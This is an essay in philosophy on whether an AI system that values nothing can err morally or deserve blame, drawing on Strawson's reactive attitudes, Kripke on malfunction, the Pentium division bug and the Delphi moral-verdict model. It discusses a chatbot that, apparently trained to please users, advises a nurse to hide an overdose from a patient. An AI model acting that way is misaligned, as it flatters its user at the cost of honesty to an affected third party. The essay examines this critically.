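# Can an AI System That Values Nothing Make a Moral Mistake or Deserve Blame?

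## What resentment and blame respond to

People are morally responsible for what they do when others can properly praise or blame them for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, to call a person responsible is roughly to credit them with certain powers and capacities, and to see their behaviour as arising from these in the right way. Philosophers developed their accounts of those powers for human beings, treating ordinary adults as the standard case and small children or people with severe mental illness as the hard ones. Computer programs now give moral advice and sometimes injure people, but it is unclear how far talk of moral mistakes and blame applies to them.

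Suppose a nurse gives a patient twice the intended dose of a painkiller. The patient is unharmed and suspects nothing. The nurse asks a colleague whether to say anything, and the colleague says no, what the patient doesn't know won't hurt him. That evening the nurse asks a chatbot the same question and gets nearly the same answer. If the answer is wrong because the patient has a right to know, it is equally wrong both times. Yet the patient, on learning of this, might well resent the colleague but would more likely want somebody to fix the chatbot. We need an account of what resentment responds to in order to tell whether these reactions reflect a real difference between the colleague and the chatbot or only a prejudice.

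### Strawson on resentment

*Freedom and Resentment*, by the philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962), tries to settle a dispute about determinism, the thesis that every event has a cause. One side held that blame and punishment lose their justification if determinism is true. The other side replied that blame steers behaviour in socially desirable directions, and would do so even if determinism were true. Strawson thought this reply left out something vital, which he looked for in the feelings people have in their dealings with one another, such as gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and love. He called these feelings the reactive attitudes.

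If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but the contempt will cause a resentment that the accident does not. Similarly, you owe little gratitude to someone whose plans benefited you only as a side effect. Resentment and gratitude respond to what philosophers now call quality of will, the regard or lack of regard for others that an action expresses. Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, counts good will, ill will and indifference among its varieties. Indifference is the relevant one for the nurse's colleague, who wishes the patient no harm but gives his claim to the truth no weight.

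Strawson argued that resentment rests on a demand that other people show us some degree of goodwill. We make the same demand on behalf of third parties, and feel indignation when someone flouts it. We also make it of ourselves, and feel guilt when we fail to meet it.

Resentment can give way for two different reasons. If someone lands on your foot because a stranger shoved him, you drop your resentment when you hear "He was pushed". You still think of him as a responsible adult, but you have learned that the injury expressed no disregard for you. If a two-year-old deliberately stamps on your foot, "He's only a child" is a reason to drop your resentment even though he meant it, because you can't yet make the full demand of him. De Mesel (2022) notes in *Taking the Straight Path. P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility* that the literature calls pleas of the first kind excuses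 and pleas of the second kind exemptions. The colleague would have an excuse if he had misheard and thought the doctor had already told the patient everything. The nurse's small son would have an exemption if he had given the same answer over breakfast.

An excuse presupposes an agent who could have shown ill will but did not. So if the chatbot is not that kind of agent, "it didn't know" does not excuse it, just as it would not excuse a road sign that points the wrong way. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, accordingly treats AI systems as candidates for exemption, which seems the right category to consider.

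We tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards people we exempt. We see the person as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". This attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude or forgiveness. Strawson wrote that you can fight or negotiate with someone you see wholly in this way, but you can't quarrel or reason with him.

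The fact that the patient thinks of the chatbot as a thing to repair does not prove that it is exempt. Strawson allowed that we can look at normal adults objectively for a while, to escape the strain of involvement, for reasons of policy, or from curiosity. A hospital manager, for example, may see the whole nursing staff as a source of error rates. Exemption also comes in degrees. Strawson described parents' dealings with young children as a compromise that shifts steadily away from objectivity as the children grow up.

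We also cannot infer who is responsible directly from people's feelings. Strawson later tried to rule out that inference in a 1995 reply to the philosopher Rajendra Prasad. He conceded that one of his arguments about determinism had failed, and he listed conditions for responsible action: freedom from overwhelming compulsion, the means and opportunity to act otherwise, knowledge of what one is doing, and a choice made in the light of one's beliefs, preferences and attitudes, including moral ones. On De Mesel's reading, the reactive attitudes explain why human beings have a concept of responsibility, while the listed conditions govern how it applies. If so, a chatbot is not responsible just because many users are furious with it.

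### Three kinds of responsibility

Resentment is one of several responses that go with holding someone responsible. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), David Shoemaker argued that a full theory of responsibility needs three conceptions of it. An act is attributable to an agent when it reveals something morally good or bad about them. The agent is answerable for the act when others can properly ask them to justify it, and accountable when others can properly direct resentment, demands or sanctions at them for it. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, links attributability to assessments of character, answerability to judgement, and accountability to regard.

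In one of Shoemaker's examples, George gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary, although they are her least favorite flowers and she has dropped increasingly heavy hints. The gift reveals his inattentiveness, and Martha could ask him why he does it and expect an answer. But she feels disappointment rather than resentment, seeks no sanction, and after some years stops hinting. Shoemaker takes George to be answerable but not accountable. His example of attributability without answerability is the mother of a serial killer, who still cares about her son though she judges him worthless. Her devotion reflects who she is, but she may have no reason for it that she could give if asked.

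In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to a paper with nearly the same title, Smith (2012) holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Suppose Martha loses patience one year and says resentfully that she can't stand carnations. Nothing about George or his gift has changed, so it is hard to see how he could have become responsible in a new sense. Smith argues that the two reactions differ because failures differ in seriousness and people differ in how they respond. This seems right about George. Smith is less sure about the mother. She suspects that a shared history does give the mother reasons, but admits that she sees no way to settle the matter with examples.

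Another of Smith's arguments bears more directly on machines. If attributability required only that some trait explain how a person behaves, it would cover far too much. Obsessive-compulsive disorder explains a great deal of what some people do, yet nobody who knows of a woman's illness calls her a coward because she is afraid to leave the house. Chatbots also have stable tendencies, such as agreeing with whoever is asking, and such a tendency can explain the nurse's bad advice without being a vice. Shoemaker's own view, as Tollon presents it, also requires more than explanation, since the act must express one of the agent's cares or commitments. Tollon considers the three conceptions separately and finds AI exempt under each, because it lacks, respectively, cares, judgement, and any ability to weigh the interests of others. Even if Smith is right that the three are really one, they are worth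 distinguishing for machines, because a reason to deny a machine one of them may not be a reason to deny it another.

### Fitting, useful and merely felt

"Should the patient blame the chatbot?" combines several questions. One is whether he will feel resentment, which is a matter for psychology. Another is whether his resentment would do any good. Perhaps it would, if enough angry patients moved the company to improve its product. A third is whether resentment would be fitting, meaning whether the chatbot really has the features that resentment attributes to it. To resent something is to see it as having shown ill will or disregard. If the chatbot showed neither, resentment toward it is not fitting, however natural or useful it may be.

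Philosophers who study value call a reason that shows an attitude is useful, but not that it is fitting, the wrong kind of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* illustrates this with happiness. If people who desire happiness are less likely to get it, that is a good reason not to desire it, but it does not show that happiness is undesirable. Strawson made the same type of complaint against those who defended blame by its good effects. He did not deny those effects, but he said that usefulness was not the right sort of basis for the practice as we understand it.

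Punishment can be useful even when it isn't deserved. Tollon observes that parents punish small children because it helps them develop, not because they deserve it. Resentment of the colleague, in contrast, may still be fitting even if it is pointless because he has since retired and will never hear of the matter.

Unlike resentment, anger does not always involve a judgment about someone's will. Tollon describes a phone that fails at the moment of a purchase. Anger at the thwarted goal can be fitting, since the phone did thwart it. But a phone is not a proper target for anger that seeks retribution, even if throwing it against the wall brings relief. Whether people who shout at software are making a mistake therefore depends on which kind of anger they feel.

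Strawson held that the general framework of attitudes such as resentment comes with human society, and that it neither needs nor permits a justification from outside. He would therefore have rejected a demand for proof that resentment is ever fitting. But he left plenty of room for criticism within the framework, which is where the question of whether a chatbot is a proper target of resentment belongs. The answer may depend partly on what blame is for, since some philosophers think blame is a message that its target must be able to understand.

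### What it is to value something

The colleague gave the patient's claim no weight. If we criticize him for that, we assume that he gives weight to some things and should have given weight to this claim too. Giving weight to something is usually called valuing it.

The modern discussion of valuing owes much to *Free Agency* (Watson 1975), which separates valuing from desiring. A squash player suffering a humiliating defeat wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. Neither sees any good in the act, not even a small good outweighed by better reasons against it; they desire it in spite of themselves. Watson distinguished a person's motivational system, which moves the person to act, from the valuational system, the considerations the person uses to judge what is worth doing. He thought that animals have appetites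 and perhaps passions, but no valuational system.

Someone can use moral language without valuing what it expresses. A person brought up to think that divorce is wicked may go on saying so, and feel guilty at the thought of it, while seeing no justification for staying married. Watson classed such attitudes with appetites because they persist whatever the person's own judgement is. There is a stronger doubt about a language model, which learns its moral vocabulary from enormous quantities of human writing and could use "wicked" and "unfair" fluently without valuing anything at all.

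Watson later decided that his paper had run valuing together with judging something good. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account keeps them apart. As Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, reports it, to value something for its own sake is to meet four conditions:

- one believes that it is good, valuable or worthy;
- one is prone to various emotions about it, depending on circumstances;
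- one is disposed to experience those emotions as merited;
- one is disposed to treat considerations about it as reasons for action.

A person who values opera believes it has worth, is disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance, considers that disappointment appropriate, and gives opera some priority when planning the week. Kubala disputes only that the belief is necessary. A man who thinks professional sport is worthless may become absorbed in a football tournament, grieve over the defeats, feel no shame about grieving, and arrange his evenings around the matches, while still denying that football has any value. Kubala argues that he values football anyway, and the example is persuasive. On either view, valuing something involves caring about it and treating it as a source of reasons.

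Many things that resemble valuing lack this core. A medical ethics textbook contains the sentence that patients have a right to the truth, but no one thinks the book cares about patients. A thermostat has a goal in the engineer's sense, since it switches the heating on whenever the room gets too cold. In machine learning, reward is a number that a training procedure uses to adjust a program so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. A program trained this way may find ingenious ways to get high scores. It would then have something like Watson's motivational system, but it may or may not have a valuational one. Watson warned that the two are hard to tell apart from behaviour, because valuing something is partly a matter of being disposed to try to get it.

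Suppose a system values nothing. It may store every moral principle in print and pursue its goals with skill, but it cares about none of this, and nothing counts as a reason for it. This is a supposition, not a finding about any actual machine. Tollon claimed something close to it about the AI of 2022, arguing that any values such systems stand for come from the people who design and deploy them. This argument is weak, since people also get their values from somewhere. Whether existing systems value anything depends largely on how one reads Scheffler's conditions. If treating something as a reason is only a disposition to let it affect one's decisions, a chatbot that reliably takes patients' rights into account may come close to meeting that condition. It is far harder to argue that the chatbot has emotions about patients' rights and experiences those emotions as merited. Anyone who thinks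 valuing consists only of the right dispositions will doubt that every existing system values nothing.

### Wrong verdicts and moral errors

A wrong verdict is an output with mistaken moral content, whatever produced it. The colleague and the chatbot both produced one. A moral error is a mistaken moral judgement that belongs to whoever made it, which means the judge has gone wrong as well as the answer.

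Kubala (2025) writes in *Aesthetic Reactive Attitudes and Artistic Responsibility* that whether someone hits all the right notes of a Chopin étude reveals in itself nothing about that person's attitudes. Lazy playing would reveal something about them. A wrong verdict is like a wrong note because it falls short of a standard but doesn't by itself show whether it expresses anything about the person who gave it. The colleague who misheard the question gave a wrong verdict but made no moral error, unlike the colleague who heard it correctly. When we criticise the second colleague, on Smith's account, we are saying that his own evaluation of the reasons is mistaken.

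A system without valuings might be able to make a moral error, and not just give wrong verdicts. Watson came to think that one can judge a thing good without valuing it. If so, perhaps a system that cares about nothing could judge that the patient's right to know counts for little, and be mistaken. The mistake would be its own in the way that a false belief about geography might be. But Watson had remarked in his original paper that a person who stepped back from every normative judgement at once would have no standpoint left and would no longer be an agent. People who judge the Icelandic sagas valuable but are left cold by them do care about other things. It is much less clear whether a system could make such judgements if nothing mattered to it. It is also unclear how far an agent must understand moral reasons to count as morally competent.

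A person can also make a moral mistake without deserving blame. A conscientious doctor may think hard about a difficult case, reach the wrong conclusion, and deserve no resentment, because the judgement, though her own, showed no disregard for anyone.

A malfunction is different. It occurs when a device fails to do what its makers built or meant it to do. If the chatbot's makers trained it to give honest advice and a software fault turned a "yes" into a "no", the wrong verdict came from a malfunction. The verdict would be just as wrong, but not a malfunction, if they had trained it to say whatever users like to hear and the nurse was hoping for permission to keep quiet.

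## The Pentium chip that divided wrongly

In 1993 Intel began selling the Pentium, a processor for personal computers that divided about twice as fast as its predecessor, the 486. Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, was using several computers to add up the reciprocals of twin primes (primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13). In October 1994 he noticed that a Pentium's total differed from a 486's by far more than rounding could explain. As Nicely (2011) recounts in *Pentium FDIV flaw*, he traced the difference to a single division, 1 by 824,633,702,441, and then ruled out other possible causes. He got the same wrong answer from a second Pentium with a different make of circuit board, from a spreadsheet, and from a display machine in a local office supply store.

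The engineer Tim Coe soon found a pair of numbers that produced a larger error:

- 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 = 1.33382045 (correct)
- 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 = 1.33373907 (flawed Pentium)

The two quotients agree only in their first four digits. Multiplying the quotient by 3,145,727 and subtracting the result from 4,195,835 should give 0, but a flawed Pentium gave 256.

### The missing entries

In long division you estimate, at each step, how many times the divisor goes into the remainder. The Pentium took its estimates from a table of 2,048 cells built into the chip. The leading digits of the divisor and the remainder selected a cell, which supplied a whole number from −2 to 2. If an estimate was slightly too high, a negative estimate at the next step could correct it. But five cells that should have held 2 held 0, and later steps could not correct an error that large. Ordinary calculations hardly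 ever reached those cells, so only about one random division in nine billion went wrong.

Intel and later investigators disagree about how the cells came to be empty. *The Truth Behind the Pentium Bug* (Halfhill, 1995) gives Intel's version, in which an engineer prepared a correct table, a faulty script left out five entries when copying it into the circuit design, and nobody checked the copy. Shirriff (2024) doubts this in *Intel's $475 million error*. He examined the chip under a microscope, worked out the table from the pattern of transistors, and found 16 entries missing, 11 of them harmless. The gaps are exactly those that using the wrong boundary line to calculate the table would produce, so he thinks the engineers made a mathematical mistake.

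The Pentium's fault was in its design, which each chip followed exactly. In a breakdown, by contrast, a particular device departs from its design, as when a memory chip goes bad. Halfhill called the Pentium's fault a software bug encoded in hardware, and denied that it was a defect like that of a faulty appliance. It still counts as a malfunction, because the chip didn't do what Intel meant it to do.

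Comparing results from two computers often exposes a breakdown in one of them. Nicely encountered more than fifty machine errors in later years, some caused by defective memory chips, and in several cases he became suspicious only because a second computer gave a different result. A second Pentium would have given the same wrong answer as the first, because it had the same design fault. But design faults do not always produce consistent errors. Some early models of Intel's 386 processor multiplied wrongly only at certain temperatures and voltages, because their layout left too little electrical margin, and this would have looked like a breakdown to a user.

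### Whom the customers blamed

Intel had found the fault in its own tests by the summer of 1994, and it corrected the design of later chips without announcing the problem. When the story came out in November, Intel offered replacements only to customers who could convince its engineers that they needed the accuracy. It calculated that a typical spreadsheet user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold Pentium computers but also made a rival processor, put the figure at once every 24 days and stopped shipping its Pentium computers. Halfhill explains that much of the gap came from assumptions about users. Intel assumed 1,000 divisions a day, while IBM assumed 4.2 million. On 20 December Intel gave in and offered a new chip to anyone who asked. The following month it announced a $475 million charge against its earnings.

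The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Intel, in Shift, to Offer Free Replacement of Flawed Chip* that many customers were infuriated when Intel admitted it had known about the flaw since the summer. Intel had also grilled people who asked for replacements about whether they really needed them. Its chief executive, Andrew Grove, conceded that this had seemed "arrogant and uncaring" to some people, and apologised. Two days later Mitroff (1994), a professor of business policy, wrote Grove an open letter accusing him of playing down the crisis and making life as hard as possible for customers.

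In these accounts, people are angry with Intel, and nobody is angry with the chip. The damage the chip did does not explain that anger. Nicely largely agreed with Intel that the fault would not affect most people, and says that none of roughly a million users had noticed it in over a year of worldwide use. Customers could complain that they had paid for a processor that divided accurately, but a free replacement would have met that complaint without any apology. Grove apologised because customers also resented the secrecy and the questioning, which they took to show that Intel did not care about them. This fits Strawson's claim that resentment responds to disregard and not simply to injury. It is weaker evidence about machines in general, because people are little tempted to resent a processor that never talks to anyone.

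### Faulty by whose standard?

Saying that five cells were wrongly empty assumes that the chip was for dividing. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued, in a long 1982 footnote and a 1984 lecture, that the physical facts about a machine cannot determine what it is for. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs the argument from a transcript of the lecture. "Nultiplication" is an operation that gives the product of two numbers if they are below some enormous limit, and zero otherwise. If the limit is high enough, a machine that multiplies and a machine that nultiplies will give the same answer to every problem anyone ever sets them. You can't tell them apart by asking what each would do with larger numbers if it never malfunctioned, because what counts as a malfunction depends on which operation the machine is supposed to perform. Giving the true product of numbers above the limit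 would be correct for a multiplier but a malfunction for a nultiplier.

Kripke concluded that "is malfunctioning" does not name a physical property. A machine malfunctions only relative to some program, and we identify an ordinary machine's program from its designers' intentions. We would not be able to do this for a device that fell from the sky.

The same argument works for the Pentium. Let "pentivision" be the operation that matches division except on the affected pairs of numbers, where it gives whatever a flawed Pentium returns. Every flawed Pentium performs pentivision perfectly. Suppose a computer museum orders an exact copy of the 1994 chip so that visitors can see the famous bug. The copy has the same transistors in the same places as the chip Intel had to replace, but it ought to return 1.33373907 for Coe's pair, and the museum would send it back if it returned the correct quotient,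 1.33382045.

*Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser, 2012) presents a version of the argument in a blog post, and several readers objected that anyone who understands a computer can look inside and see what it is doing. Shirriff looked inside the Pentium. Looking inside can show what the chip will return for any pair of numbers, but Shirriff could call 16 entries missing only because he also knew the mathematics of division and knew that Intel wanted a divider. The layout is some evidence of what Intel wanted, since nobody would draw such a boundary by accident, but the same layout would be misleading evidence in the museum's copy.

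Kripke was attacking functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by their causal roles, much as a program is defined by its steps rather than the machine that runs it. He thought the brain had no designer whose intentions we could consult, and so no definite program. Philosophers still dispute this conclusion. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (Stabler, 1987) argues that the standard account of physical computation can escape Kripke's criticism without circularity. Burgess could not see how Kripke's argument was supposed to apply to versions of functionalism that don't mention programs. For chips and other artefacts, we need only the more modest claim that what counts as a fault depends on what people made the thing for, and that seems right.

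### Calculating and caring

Fred Dretske went further and denied that calculators really work with numbers. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he argued that symbols are information only if they have some relevance for whatever is manipulating them. A calculator turns a 2 and a 9 into an 11, but only its user takes these marks to stand for numbers. On this view, the people using the Pentium divided badly, because the chip itself was not dividing.

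Hauser and Rapaport (2005), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, debate an earlier version of this argument. Dretske had proposed in 1985 that computers lack a connection between their symbols and the world, like the one a person's word "dog" gets from seeing and hearing dogs. Hauser replies that nobody sees or hears numbers. At most, we could ask that someone who uses numerals be able to count things, and a pocket calculator can count key presses. This is a good answer to the demand for a connection with the world, but it doesn't meet the demand for relevance, because the number of key presses makes no difference to the calculator. Rapaport suggests that calculators think in a weak sense of the word but not in a strong one. Similarly, we could say that the Pentium got a division wrong in a weak sense, meaning only that its output was wrong.

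John Haugeland, another philosopher, put the missing relevance in terms of caring, complaining that computers don't give a damn. He explained the idea to Pagondiotis in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006) by distinguishing two kinds of intentionality, the philosophers' word for being about something. The sentences in a medical textbook are about patients because people use them that way, so their intentionality is derivative. Original intentionality doesn't come from anything else. Haugeland argued that nothing can have original intentionality unless it can be right or wrong about things, and that this depends on commitment. A scientist, for example, has to care whether theory and observation conflict.

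In Nicely's research that autumn, his computers produced two totals that could not both be right. Nicely, unlike the computers, was troubled by this and spent weeks looking for the cause.

If Haugeland is right, a system that values nothing cannot be mistaken even about geography, let alone about a patient's right to the truth. His reasons for thinking that computers cannot care are less convincing. He told Pagondiotis that people can refuse to follow the rules they are given, while a computer has to execute whichever program has the highest priority. One might reply that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is just following a higher-priority rule. Haugeland called that idea "absurd, and even vile", which is not an argument. It would also have been easy to write a program that noticed Nicely's discrepancy and repeated the calculation on other machines. If that is not caring about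 the answer, we need to know what else caring involves. Scheffler's account of valuing suggests that it involves emotions experienced as merited, and such a program would have no emotions about the discrepancy.

### Keshet's argument about language models

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, draws much the same distinction, between intrinsic and derived intentionality, and applies it to large language models. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one is mistaken. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is "not mistaken but malfunctioning", because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet thinks that language models are like the thermometer in this respect. His argument has four premises:

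1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency. A deliberate deception expresses a commitment that the deceiver can be asked to answer for. A movement during an epileptic seizure does not.
2. Commitment-bearing agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action, which means taking what one does as one's own. A person who intends to keep a promise understands what would count as breaking it.
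3. Such agency is a form of free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Systems based on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, lack both intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.

He concludes that these systems are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility. The conclusion follows without the third premise. The first premise is close to Smith's view that responsibility is answerability, although philosophers who base agency on desires might reject it. The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise.

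Keshet defends the fourth premise by describing how language models work. A model calculates a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The model learned these probabilities from training to predict human text, and its training objective includes no measure of meaning or truth. In his view, models that process images or reason step by step are no different in kind, because they still select their outputs statistically.

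He is right that picking a word at random is not making a choice, but someone who believes in machine agency can agree. Even if the software always picked the most likely word, we would still have to ask whether the model is an agent. The point about training is not decisive either. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, yet it produced creatures that understand things. Developers also train models in other ways after the prediction stage, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. To support the fourth premise, we would need to know what training has produced, and we can't infer that from the training objective alone.

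Among the objections Keshet answers is one based on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The objection is that if this works well enough, the system is an agent. Keshet replies that a useful way of predicting a system does not make its states meaningful to it. This would not have persuaded Dennett, who did not accept that people have a deeper kind of meaning that such machines lack. But the reply is sound as a point about blame. We can predict a chess program by supposing that it wants to win, but this does not make it fitting to resent the program for winning.

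Keshet's reply to functionalism is weaker. He says a system could match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. Functionalists can agree, because they also care about what happens in between, such as how a belief combines with other beliefs and with desires. They would want to know whether anything inside a language model plays those roles. Keshet could turn to Kripke's argument against functionalism, but that argument would imply that brains have no definite program either. Keshet would then need another account of how human thoughts get their meaning, and he deliberately takes no position on that.

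Compatibilists hold that people can act freely even if earlier causes determine what they do. On one version, an action is free if the process behind it responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this but says that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern what models do. That contrast is doubtful, because a statistical description of a model doesn't show that it ignores reasons, just as a chemical description of a brain doesn't show that its owner does. One could test this by varying the reasons and checking whether the answers change appropriately. Keshet also says that a model's answers may support keeping promises in one conversation and justify breaking them in another, and that the model has no capacity to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves in this way too. Being unable to reconcile the contradiction would count against the models, but he offers no test of it.

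If a system values nothing, we can avoid much of this dispute. Nothing counts as a reason for such a system, so it has no commitments to answer for, and Keshet's first premise is enough to rule out blame. He also compares a model to a thermometer to argue that it can't even be mistaken. Unlike the argument against blame, this one depends on trained models lacking intrinsic meaning, which he has not shown.

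### A table that nobody wrote

There is also a problem with saying that a language model has merely malfunctioned. Intel's engineers could compare their table with the mathematics of division and see which cells were wrong. A large language model contains billions of numbers or more, which a training procedure set automatically. Nobody picked any of them to make the model say something in particular about patients' rights. It is still clear what would count as a breakdown, since a memory fault, for example, might corrupt some of the numbers. But a design fault is a failure to do what the makers meant, and there are at least three places to look for what the makers of a trained model meant.

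When the chatbot told the nurse to keep quiet about the double dose, its answer may have been a success by the objective of predicting human text, since her colleague said nearly the same thing. Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, and if those rules call for honesty and concern for third parties, the answer was a failure. Judged by the user's purposes, the answer served the nurse well if she wanted permission to say nothing, but badly if she wanted to do right by the patient, who was not a user.

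On Kripke's argument, whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its makers intended. For an AI system, those intentions may not favour the published rules over the training objective, because the makers chose both. They may want a product that is honest and also one that customers enjoy using. Intel's engineers had no such conflict, because everyone involved wanted the chip to divide correctly. When a developer's aims conflict, the same answer can be a malfunction relative to one aim but not another.

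Even if everyone agreed on a chatbot's purpose, it could fulfill that purpose and still give the nurse the wrong answer. Anyone who doubted a Pentium's division could multiply the quotient by the divisor and compare the result with the original number. There is no similar check on a moral verdict, and philosophers disagree about what makes one wrong.

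## Delphi, a program built to give moral verdicts

On 14 October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a research laboratory in Seattle, opened a website called Ask Delphi. Visitors typed in an action or a question and got a short moral verdict, such as "It's rude" or "It's okay". Metz (2021), in *Can a machine learn morality?*, reported more than three million visits in the first few weeks. Delphi was smaller and cruder than later chatbots, but it gave only moral verdicts, and its makers published its training data. That makes it easier to examine whether its wrong verdicts were moral errors and, if so, whose.

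### How a question became a verdict

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe how they built Delphi in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They started with UNICORN, a version of Google's language model T5 with extra training in everyday common sense. UNICORN had 11 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They then trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements, which they named the Commonsense Norm Bank.

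Most of the examples came from an older dataset. Its compilers had gathered everyday situations from sources such as the Dear Abby advice column and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Paid online workers then wrote rules of thumb about these situations, such as that it's rude to run the blender at 5am. Jiang and colleagues split each rule into an action and a judgement. They also rephrased many actions as questions and reversed some rules so that the program would learn to disagree as well as agree. According to The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021), the judgements came from the workers, not Reddit's users, and the workers had instructions to follow what they took to be American moral norms.

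When a visitor typed "ignoring a phone call from my friend", Delphi generated the kind of answer paired with similar texts in its training data, with no list of principles to consult. The answer classed the action as good, bad or discretionary (up to you) and added a short comment, in this case "it's rude". If the visitor added "with whom I just had a fight", the comment changed to "it's ok".

Jiang and colleagues give Delphi's accuracy as 92.8%, the average of two tests on examples kept out of its training. In each test, three workers judged by majority whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible. They accepted 91.2% of Delphi's comments on actions and 94.3% of its responses to moral statements. Delphi picked the same one of the three classes as the original label only 80.4% of the time. GPT-3, a general language model of the period, scored 60.2% overall when given no examples and 82.8%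 when given thirty.

The fullest account of Delphi is *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). It describes Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgements of American participants, most of them white and educated. It also reports that the newer GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. All these percentages measure agreement with people.

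### Genocide, beer and potatoes

Visitors soon found questions that Delphi got badly wrong. IFLScience's *Ethical AI Trained To Offer Moral Advice* reports that Delphi answered "you should" when asked whether to commit genocide "if it makes everybody happy". The Verge found that it condemned "drunk driving" but accepted "having a few beers while driving because it hurts no-one". A psychologist quoted by Metz found that it approved of killing one person to save 100 others but disapproved of killing one to save 101. The philosopher Colin Allen recalled in Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines?* that Delphi condemned people for mashing potatoes "violently" to feed their children.

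Adding "without apologizing" to something harmless, such as standing still, also made Delphi call it rude. AI Weirdness' *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo?* offers a plausible explanation. People seldom mention a missing apology unless one was due, so a program that predicts people's answers may treat the phrase as a sign of rudeness. The resulting verdict is a reasonable guess about how people talk, but it has nothing to do with whether standing still is rude.

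*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) argued that better training would not fix the underlying problem. Delphi's makers called it a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe about right and wrong. Talat and colleagues replied that a program that gives moral judgements is prescribing, whatever its makers call it. They also objected to treating the average opinion as the correct one. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the average of many people's guesses at the weight of an ox came very close to the truth. Weighing the ox gave the right answer to compare with the guesses, but no measurement can settle a moral question in this way. In parts of Europe most people may be prejudiced against Roma, and averaging their views would only reproduce the prejudice. Talat and colleagues also argued that nobody could answer for Delphi's verdicts. Each worker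 could defend their own judgements, but Delphi used these to produce new ones that no individual held.

In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports moral opinions from many countries without endorsing them. The comparison suits the Norm Bank better than the website, Ask Delphi. A survey reports what share of respondents disapprove of abortion. In its early days, according to Metz's article, Ask Delphi answered a question about having an abortion with "Delphi says: you should". The makers later changed "says" to "speculates" and added a warning not to use the answers as advice, which looks like a concession about how they had presented it.

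Still, Talat and colleagues go too far if they mean that nobody can produce a moral sentence without prescribing. An anthropologist who has studied a village may tell a visitor "you mustn't whistle after dark" without objecting to whistling herself. Whether she is prescribing depends on how she offers the sentence and how the visitor takes it.

Jiang and colleagues took no side on whether moral truths exist. If they do, the average of many people's judgements might be closer to them than a single judgement, as with guesses at the number of marbles in a jar. Averaging works when people's mistakes point in different directions and cancel out, but it does not remove a prejudice that most of them share. Jiang and colleagues accept that shared prejudice is a problem. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who first proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgements and later argued that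 general principles of justice must correct those patterns.

### Predicting an opinion and having one

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares Delphi to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. Such a system would be poor at mathematics because it would copy common mistakes, like the belief that dividing a number always makes it smaller.

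Jiang and colleagues report, as one of Delphi's failures, that it called genocide "okay" if it creates jobs. This verdict was wrong as a prediction of the crowdworkers' judgments, since hardly any of them would have agreed, and it was also morally wrong. To separate these two standards, we need a case where the crowdworkers are morally wrong.

Suppose somebody had built a Delphi in an American slaveholding town in 1850, with the respectable citizens as its workers. They all think it wrong to rob a neighbour and wrong to help a slave escape. They are right about the first and mistaken about the second. The program could then produce four kinds of answer:

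| | Morally right | Morally wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the citizens | Robbing a neighbour: "It's wrong" | Helping a slave escape: "It's wrong" |
| Differs from the citizens | Helping a slave escape: "It's good" | Robbing a neighbour: "It's okay" |

An accuracy score like Delphi's would count both answers in the top row as successes. If the program approved of helping the slave, its makers would have to call this a malfunction and might retrain it until it condemned the escape.

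An abolitionist visiting the town might bet a friend that he can guess how the citizens will answer. If he says "wrong" to both questions and wins, he has made no moral error, because he was predicting their opinions rather than giving his own. If Delphi was only predicting, it was in the same position, and its verdict on genocide and jobs was just a bad guess about American workers' opinions.

But, as with Keshet's language models, we can't tell from the training objective what the program was doing. Children also learn a lot of morality by being corrected until they agree with their parents, and we don't conclude that they are only predicting what their parents will say.

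Delphi's makers wanted it to do more than agree with the workers, so they also tested it for bias, using a standard from the United Nations. They paired 38 human rights with 213 groups of people and counted it as bias whenever Delphi failed to affirm a sentence such as "poor people have the right to own property". It failed in 1.3% of cases. When they changed "have" to "should have", the figure fell to 0.2%, so some of the failures may have reflected how the world treats poor people rather than a view about how it should treat them. They then had workers judge 78,131 questions from the website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and retrained the program on the answers. The failure rate on the original wording fell to 0.7%.

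### Whose error was it?

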